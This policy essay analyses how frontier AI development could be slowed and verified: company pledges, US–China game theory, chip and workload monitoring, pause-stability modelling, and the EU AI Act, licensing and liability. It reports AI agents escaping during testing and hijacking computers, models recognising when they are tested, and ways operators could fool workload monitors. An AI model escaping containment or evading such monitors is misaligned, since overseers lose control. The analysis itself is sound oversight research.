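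Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown. The Hugging Face breach had convinced him, as had AI's growing role in its own development. He thought that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier company to act as if the breach had happened to it, since similar but milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

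Amodei's plan calls for outside evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Of these measures, a company can adopt only the outside evaluators on its own. Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. That is the outcome in which both players get 3, and it requires the others to join.

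*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Stokel-Walker noted that Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave their support but no details. Altman had already said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development so that society could strengthen its defences.

Such support is weak evidence of what a company would do, because in a prisoner's dilemma every player would like everyone to slow down. A promise of a particular limit would be stronger evidence. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported this on 9 September, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

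### Whether companies could slow themselves

Critics of the July statement replied that companies that want to slow down can do so. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers called on the companies themselves to coordinate pacing. Competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

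In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all of his proposals benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering, and its shares began trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

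The two-player game is a partial defence of the companies. If rivals will race regardless, a company that slows down gives up its position and may hardly change the danger. A company that wants a rule for everyone but refuses to follow it alone is not necessarily hypocritical, just as someone can vote for a tax without sending the government extra money.

The defence is weaker for measures that require little sacrifice. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved. A company could also publish a conditional pledge, such as one to delay its next training run by three months if three named rivals did the same and outsiders confirmed it. If the rivals refused, the company would lose nothing. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers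 to pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, already gave companies four versions to work from, ranging from voluntary to legally required. But the clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI have written about their competitors mostly let them relax their own safeguards if others are less careful.

Companies have slowed down on their own to some extent. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, though Axios later described the pause as covering parts of its frontier development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved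 more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. These moves go beyond the brief release delays of earlier years and count against the claim that no developer will give up any speed alone.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such delays would gain. The group's model suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. If it kept this up as progress accelerated, the model suggests that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company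 wait 60 to 90 days, and the estimated delay from that is about two months. All of these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a company can make a real sacrifice without slowing AI much. Companies ask for a rule because a developer that waited 90 days alone could lose much of a lead of a few months.

Amodei argues that a careful company does more good by leading, because rivals then copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and that even the best current practice is badly inadequate. If that is right, a leading company's speed adds to the pressure it cites as its reason not to slow down.

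Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, as it promised. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. If they earn much less than the engineers beside them, they may hope for a job at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have desks inside banks because governments require it. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss does little to raise the chance of catching a company that breaks an agreement with its rivals. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would address the risk of dismissal but not Karpf's concern about pay.

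A country could also slow down before others agree to. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the pause to catch up. In an assurance game, it might slow down too, if it had doubted American intentions until then. A short pause would let the United States learn which game the two countries are playing without giving up much, provided it could see how China responded.

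## Whether a slowdown could be verified, and for how long

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, American officials would need to verify that Chinese developers had done so, and Chinese officials would want to verify the same of Anthropic and OpenAI. How well verification would work depends largely on what each side had promised.

### What an outsider would need to see

A delay before public release is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see online whether a model is on sale. The start of the waiting period is harder to establish because it depends on when training ended, and a company could declare an unfinished model complete to begin the period early. Outsiders would also need the company's own records to confirm that its staff had waited to use the model.

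A ceiling on training compute is harder to check, but large training runs leave physical traces because they need thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors would have to find every cluster big enough to break the limit, then confirm how much compute each one had used for training.

A government can easily confirm that an incident report has arrived, but it's hard to confirm that a company has left no incidents out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, lists the burden of proving such negative claims among the main challenges for AI agreements. Victims expose some omissions, as Hugging Face could have done if OpenAI had kept quiet in July, but only the developer knows when an agent misbehaves entirely inside the developer's own systems.

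From easiest to hardest, the promises rank roughly as follows.

| Promise | What an outsider would have to observe | How easy it is to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before public release | When training ended and when sales began | Easy, apart from the starting date |
| Keep training under a compute ceiling | Every large cluster and how much training it does | Feasible for a high ceiling, much harder for a low one |
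| Wait before internal use | Which models the company's staff and agents are running | Hard without full access to company records |
| Report incidents | Failures that the company has kept to itself | Hard unless someone outside suffers harm |
| Halt certain research | Small experiments, computer code and what researchers are working on | Hardest |

### Finding the chips

Governments can look for large computing clusters without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, energy use, customs data and whistleblowers among the methods a state can use on its own. Inspections need the host country's consent, and checks that rely on the chips themselves need an agreement about hardware.

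A chip register would track each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips and their essential parts. A register would miss chips sold before it began. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites.

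Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

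These sizes matter for where governments set the ceiling. At the chip speeds assumed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations but little more than a day to perform 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help enforce the higher limit but not the lower one. A government might still evade the higher limit by deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 could reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

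A register and a list of sites would show a rival how much computing power a country has and which sites to attack in a war. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal other sensitive information. Governments might be more willing to disclose commercial data centres, which satellites can often find anyway, than military ones. But an agreement that exempted military sites would give a country that wanted to cheat an obvious place to train models.

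### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips and install tamper-proof cameras, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or running one for customers, so they need to monitor the computing jobs to check a limit on training. They would also learn about the site's layout and defences during a visit.

Electricity use is one clue to what an AI chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external sensor to record the current flowing to a chip for 23.4 hours. Software trained to recognize the current patterns of idling and answering users flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of prohibited training, even when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising them. When training alternated with permitted work, the software caught all 188 episodes, typically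 within three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors who attached a separate monitor to each of 10,000 chips would get more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine readings before acting on them. More seriously, the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors were recording what permitted work looks like. The software would then classify training as normal and could miss it later.

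Inspectors could instead ask a developer to declare its jobs, then rerun a random sample and compare the results. This is more informative than a power reading, but it requires the developer's code, data and model. The Scientific Advisory Board suggests doing such sensitive work in neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together. Cryptography might let inspectors check jobs while seeing less of this material. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. Such a proof covers only the work a company chooses to prove, so inspectors would still have to account for all the company's other chips.

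A complete halt to training is easier to verify than a slowdown. Under a halt, inspectors need to confirm only that chips are running permitted models, whereas under a cap on training they must also measure the training that remains legal. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers measuring training more demanding but warns against neglecting it. This is a problem for Amodei and others who want training to continue at a slower pace, because a slowdown requires more advanced verification tools than a halt.

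*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that, for a slowdown of that kind, companies log every computing job and publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor would check the logs. In the paper's example, a developer that slows down cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses the freed compute to serve more customers.

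A company might cheat by labelling this work as safety research or by doing it on computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method could not withstand such cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. They also suggest using the logs to verify that a developer has waited before internal use. Competitors could learn something about a developer's priorities from the published figures, and the auditor would see much more.

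### What people can reveal

Whistleblowers can report clusters that satellites miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

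Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would help protect trade and military secrets, but the researcher may be too frightened to admit anything with a government official in the room. Both methods work best on large projects. A small, loyal team may have nobody willing to talk, and an honest employee may not know that a secret project exists.

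### Restrictions on research

Scher mainly examines how to verify a ban on certain AI research, such as the one in the draft treaty. This is difficult because experiments can be very small. About half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

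Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, though, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to notice. The research also requires skills that fairly few people have, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level. But the threat of prison would do little to deter researchers who work for a government that has decided to cheat.

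Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support such a ban. At companies that admit inspectors, an AI system could read all the code and report only apparent violations, so that inspectors never saw the rest. They would still need to know that the company had submitted everything and that the reviewing system was competent and hadn't been fooled. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that can't be explained by permitted work. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and nobody can yet predict accurately how much a given change in training will improve a model.

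One of Scher's better ideas is to look for unfamiliar methods in training on large, monitored clusters. A secret team might invent a method on eight chips, but it would need far more chips to train a frontier model with it. If it used a monitored cluster, reviewers could spot the new method. The check fails if the team has a large secret data centre, which is why Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

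AI that can do research makes a slowdown harder to verify. A secret project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any people, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could screen what AI systems on monitored chips were working on, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the screening would have to cover almost every relevant cluster.

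Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of the 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. These include software that tracks employees' work, searches of researchers' computers and official review before publication. Scher is also uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban. On this evidence, governments could probably catch open violations by well-known companies but could not be confident of finding a small state project.

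### How long an agreement could hold

Detection helps only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how that time changes during a pause. The model starts with two countries at the point when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. The leader is six months ahead of the follower.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If G is the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower advances at a speed of a + δG. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less left to learn from it, so the follower slows down. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. If diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress at the start, a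 six-month lead takes 12 months to close. Gan assumed the 12 months, taking it from the AI Futures Project's scenario and choosing the rate of diffusion to match.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months, but either could secretly continue. Gan's example gives each country these payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time
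- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances

They come from assumed values for survival and strategic control, the cost of development, and a chance of catastrophe that is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by advancing if there were no monitoring.

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a breakout, and w the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance that a breakout escapes notice for that long is e^(−mw). A country caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if

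2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring must therefore be more intense when there is less time to respond.

Both countries must also be willing to accept monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a reduction larger than its gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Given both conditions, cooperation is possible only while w is at least 6.89 months.

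The time to respond to a breakout shrinks as the pause continues, even while both countries keep their promises. Gan assumes that their computing power continues to double every six months during the pause. A follower that breaks out in the second year has more chips than one that breaks out on the first day, so it closes the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Is it below the gain of 1.5? |
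|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring intense enough to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. The example also assumes that a country can restart development immediately after discovering a breakout, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Changing the assumptions one at a time moves the date considerably:

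| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never possible |
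| The leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The time to respond to a breakout by the leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast for a real treaty. Gan had no evidence for the values placed on survival and control, and nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on diffusion from American ones. That dependence matters a lot because a follower that relies on its own research closes the gap much faster.

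The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that cared only about reaching that point first would have less to fear from a breakout.

The example is also too optimistic in assuming that there are no false alarms, which Kimpson's results suggest is unrealistic, and that inspections never expose military secrets. Its monitoring is only just strong enough to make cheating unattractive, so a breakout would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. This kind of deterrence would do little to reassure a government that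 believed its rival might cheat whatever the odds.

The threat to restart that Gan describes may not be believable either. When Gan used the simulation's much higher risks, in which a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first prefer waiting to racing. Safety research during the pause would eventually make racing less dangerous and the threat believable. With these risks, cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

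The mechanism in Gan's model is more convincing than the dates. A pause on training that lets chip production continue makes a later breakout faster, so negotiators should worry about the growth of computing power as well as its use. If neither country's compute grew, the time to respond in the model would not shrink. A chip register could help enforce a limit on new chips, though that limit would hurt the industry much more than a pause in training.

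### Which tools are ready, and who could use them

Governments could already use satellites, intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblower rewards to verify a slowdown. They could also require senior staff to sign statements that their company is complying, although staff determined to cheat would sign too. Most tools for checking what chips are doing are still prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which copies network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200s and reruns the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both the failures and the successes.

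Checks built into the chips are further off. Experts consulted by the Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether rival states could ever rely on them. The most optimistic expected large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

If governments agreed to stop training today, they might have to switch data centres off, because inspectors can confirm a shutdown without advanced tools. This is the conclusion of *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat cutting the power as the reliable last resort. But switching off a data centre also cuts off the hospitals, firms and public agencies that use its models. Better monitoring would let ordinary use continue during a pause, which would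 make the agreement much easier to accept.

No existing international body could run the whole system. The UN's Scientific Panel has the expertise to assess methods but no right to inspect. The Scientific Advisory Board suggests a simpler arrangement for large training runs. Developers would notify their government or an international body, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before renting out the chips. This would work poorly for a company such as Google, which owns its data centres, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would take the other's word that its companies had complied.

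A joint American and Chinese technical body, perhaps with inspectors from other countries, would most plausibly run the verification. It would need tools that both sides had helped to test, since each would suspect hidden flaws in the other's equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue that this technical work should begin even when a political agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

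Such an exchange could be part of the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September. American and Chinese engineers might start by trying to fool each other's sensors on a few older chips running published models. Neither country would have to reveal a secret, and both would learn how much cheating the sensors miss and how much monitoring costs, two of the numbers Gan's result depends on.

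## How agreements could change the profit in moving fast

Sensors and inspectors could show whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, but whether it wants to keep one depends largely on money. A developer that releases a model early usually earns more, at least for a while. Governments can agree on measures that shrink this reward or make waiting less costly.

### What a developer earns by being early

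*The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue, which extends the current pace over a full year, at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is about $137 million a day. If a new model would raise sales by a fifth, each day of delay would cost the company about $27 million in revenue.

Some customers who come to a developer for a new model stay. A bank that has connected a model to its own systems and trained its staff on it won't switch for a small improvement elsewhere, but a programmer who rents a model online may switch in an afternoon.

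Investors pay for expected growth. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic raised $124 million in a 2021 funding round and was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, while its revenue grew about tenfold a year. Karpf noted that before its share offering, the company boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, which is about what the US economy produces in a year. Shareholders who bought on that basis may not tolerate a long pause. A short one is still possible, since Anthropic announced its six-week training delay eleven days after its shares began trading.

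Being at the frontier also helps a company hire people, including safety researchers. A developer that slows down alone may lose those researchers when it most needs them.

Governments have six main ways to change this calculation.

| Lever | Effect on the developer | Forum that could agree on it | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access conditions | It can sell in a market only if it meets safety rules | The EU, the G7 or a group of willing states | The European Commission and national regulators |
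| Licensing with recognised national oversight | It can't sell without a licence, but one licence opens several markets | The G7, G20 or OECD | The home country's regulator, whose decisions others accept |
| Liability and insurance | It pays for harm, and insurers charge it for risk | Treaty negotiations, perhaps in the Council of Europe | Courts and insurers |
| Public purchasing | Governments buy only tested models | The G7, G20 or an AI summit | Ministries and public agencies |
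| Access to chips | It loses supplies for its next model if it breaks the rules | Talks among the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment | Export licensing offices and cloud companies |
| Permission to coordinate | Its rivals wait too, so it loses fewer customers | Talks between the United States and the EU | Competition authorities and courts |

### Market access and the EU's AI Act

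The EU already makes sales depend on safety. Its AI Act covers every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to guidance from the European Commission. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to test them by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any risks that could affect the EU as a whole, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. The risks they must reduce include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that these duties cover much of what Amodei requested in a September essay that never mentions Europe.

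The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Article 91* of the Act lets it request documents and information. Under *Article 93* it can ask a company to comply with its duties, to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

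Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores one of its requests, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company may respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

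The Commission can also make a company's promise binding. If a developer under scrutiny offered to finish certain safety tests before each release, the Commission could make that a legal duty and close the case. Companies can normally rewrite their voluntary pledges, so these pledges would be worth more if regulators did this often.

The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU waited three months for access to the model.

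### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's AI Office has begun by looking into the AI agents that escaped in the summer. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said in October that the office's requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The office wants to know, among other things, whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

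By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only the requests.

The cases may fail because the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. If those lawyers are right, Europe's strongest tool does not cover the stage at which the agents escaped. If the Commission wins, any company that wants to sell in Europe will have to answer for how it tests models, even when the testing takes place outside Europe, such as in California.

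### Whether Europe's rules have delayed a release

There is no public sign that the Commission's new powers have changed the date of any release, though earlier rules did. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research institute GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. But its data end before enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models began.

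These delays mostly affected Europeans' access rather than the overall pace of AI. Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days late, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model, but American customers had it throughout. European software developers could use it from the first day through Anthropic's programming interface.

A company can also use a delay to put pressure on a regulator. Google, Apple and Meta have held back AI products in Europe and cited EU rules. Many European policymakers suspect them of doing it to make a political point, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The companies say they are being prudent. Either explanation could be true in a given case, and voters who can't get a popular product may blame the regulator whichever it is.

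### The largest fine compared with a delay

Suppose a developer had $50 billion in revenue last year and still earns at that rate. The largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. Suppose also that its next model would add $10 billion a year to sales, that the EU provides a fifth of its revenue, and that sales are spread evenly through the year. Apart from the company's size, these figures are guesses chosen for easy arithmetic.

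| Event | Fine or lost revenue |
|---|---|
| Largest fine under the AI Act | $1.5 billion |
| New model 60 days late in the EU only | $0.3 billion |
| New model 60 days late everywhere | $1.6 billion |
| The same worldwide delay, while customers worth 5% of current revenue leave for a year | $4.1 billion |
| New model barred from the EU for a year | $2 billion |
| All the company's models barred from the EU for a year | $10 billion |

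If safety work delayed the company by 60 days in every market, the largest fine would cost it slightly less than the lost revenue, even if the fine were certain. But the company would lose less profit than revenue, because a company that sells less also spends less on running its models. If those costs took 40% of revenue, the delay would reduce profit by about $1 billion. Waiting would then be more profitable if the company put the chance of the largest fine above two thirds. If it put the chance at one in four, the fine would have to reach about $4 billion, or 8% of revenue, to make waiting worthwhile.

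The maximum is smaller still for a fast-growing company, because the Act uses the preceding year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold each year in its early growth. If a company growing at that rate reached $50 billion in revenue, the fine would be based on the previous year's $5 billion and could be at most $150 million, which is little more than a day of its current revenue.

Losing the market is a much stronger threat than the fine, but only if the order covers enough of the company's European sales. Article 93 concerns a particular model, so the company might keep selling its older ones in Europe and lose only the $2 billion that the new one would have added there. An order to recall the company's main existing model could cost it several times as much. But the Commission is less likely to issue such an order, because it would also cut off European hospitals and firms that depend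 on the model.

The company would lose more if several markets set the same conditions. If the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together provided 40% of revenue and kept the new model out for a year, the company would lose $4 billion. Once the potential loss is large enough, it becomes simpler to finish the tests before releasing the model anywhere. The G7 could negotiate such conditions, but any member could refuse, and the United States probably would.

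### Licensing and Amodei's June proposal

Under licensing, a company earns nothing from a model until a regulator approves it, whereas under a system of fines it can release the model and dispute any fine afterwards. Each day spent fixing a model that failed a test would cost the example company $27 million, so it would have good reason to do the safety work earlier.

Amodei proposed something close to this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a public agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. If the results were unacceptable, the government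 could block the model's release or reverse it. It could use this power only for the four risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to report on their models' risks at least every six months and tell the regulator about serious security incidents within 15 days. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would make it harder for a company to pick the most lenient one.

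Licensing would hold back every large developer's releases in the same way, so none would lose customers by being the only careful one. Developers might also compete to pass the tests rather than skip them, which would be an improvement if the tests are good. But Amodei wrote about deployment and did not say whether the government could stop a company from using an unlicensed model internally. The power to reverse a release would also have little effect once a developer had published the model's weights.

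That last problem explains part of the opposition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* called the plan regulatory capture and compared it to established drug companies writing approval rules so onerous that generic drugs never reach the market. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that regulation can restrain or protect large companies depending on what is in it, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies down. The compute threshold would spare most small firms but not a well-funded newcomer that publishes its model's weights. A regulator can't undo such a release, so it would have to be stricter about allowing it.

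Licensing by one country would leave developers elsewhere free to carry on. An agreement could address this by having governments recognise one another's oversight. Members would allow a model approved in any member country to be sold in all of them, and would bar models from countries without adequate oversight. Companies would also benefit, because they would go through one set of tests instead of a separate set in each country. The agreement would need minimum standards and a way to suspend recognition, because otherwise a member could attract developers with lax oversight.

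*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state laws with international texts and found that they largely share the same core, including risk assessment and published safety plans. They differ on which models and developers they cover and how soon a company must report an incident. The rules overlap enough that governments could accept one another's test reports well before they trusted one another's final decisions. Neither the Commission nor the US government has offered to do this so far.

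### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. In theory this can control how fast developers deploy, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will delay a release whenever the delay would save more in damages than it loses in sales. Liability also applies to dangers that no regulator thought to test for.

Liability gives a company less reason to wait when the possible harm exceeds what it could pay. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of hijacking agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose 60 days of extra work would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The work would prevent $2 billion of expected damage, more than the $1.6 billion that waiting costs the company in the example. But a company that could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt would reduce its own expected loss by only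 $0.5 billion, so it would release the model without waiting. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the catastrophes that pacing is meant to prevent.

Compulsory insurance helps with smaller harms, because an insurer that might have to pay will ask about security and charge a careless developer more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has caused few so far. Insurers are also unlikely to cover a $200 billion loss. Governments could require developers to buy as much cover as insurers will sell, and rely on licensing for larger harms.

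European law is moving slightly in this direction. A revised EU directive on product liability, which expressly covers software, is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data without proving that the maker was careless. Businesses and governments can't use it for their own losses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

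An international agreement could settle which country's courts hear a claim and require other countries to enforce the judgment. Without one, an Australian agency that won damages at home might have to ask an American court to collect them.

### Public purchasing and chips

Governments can refuse to buy models that haven't passed agreed tests. They could settle on a common contract clause at a summit, without a treaty or new regulator. The direct effect would be small. Anthropic put a $200 million contract at risk over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a contract of that size equals about a day and a half of revenue for the company in the example. The clause would matter more if banks, hospitals and insurers copied it. But buying much more AI, even on better conditions, would also help pay for its development.

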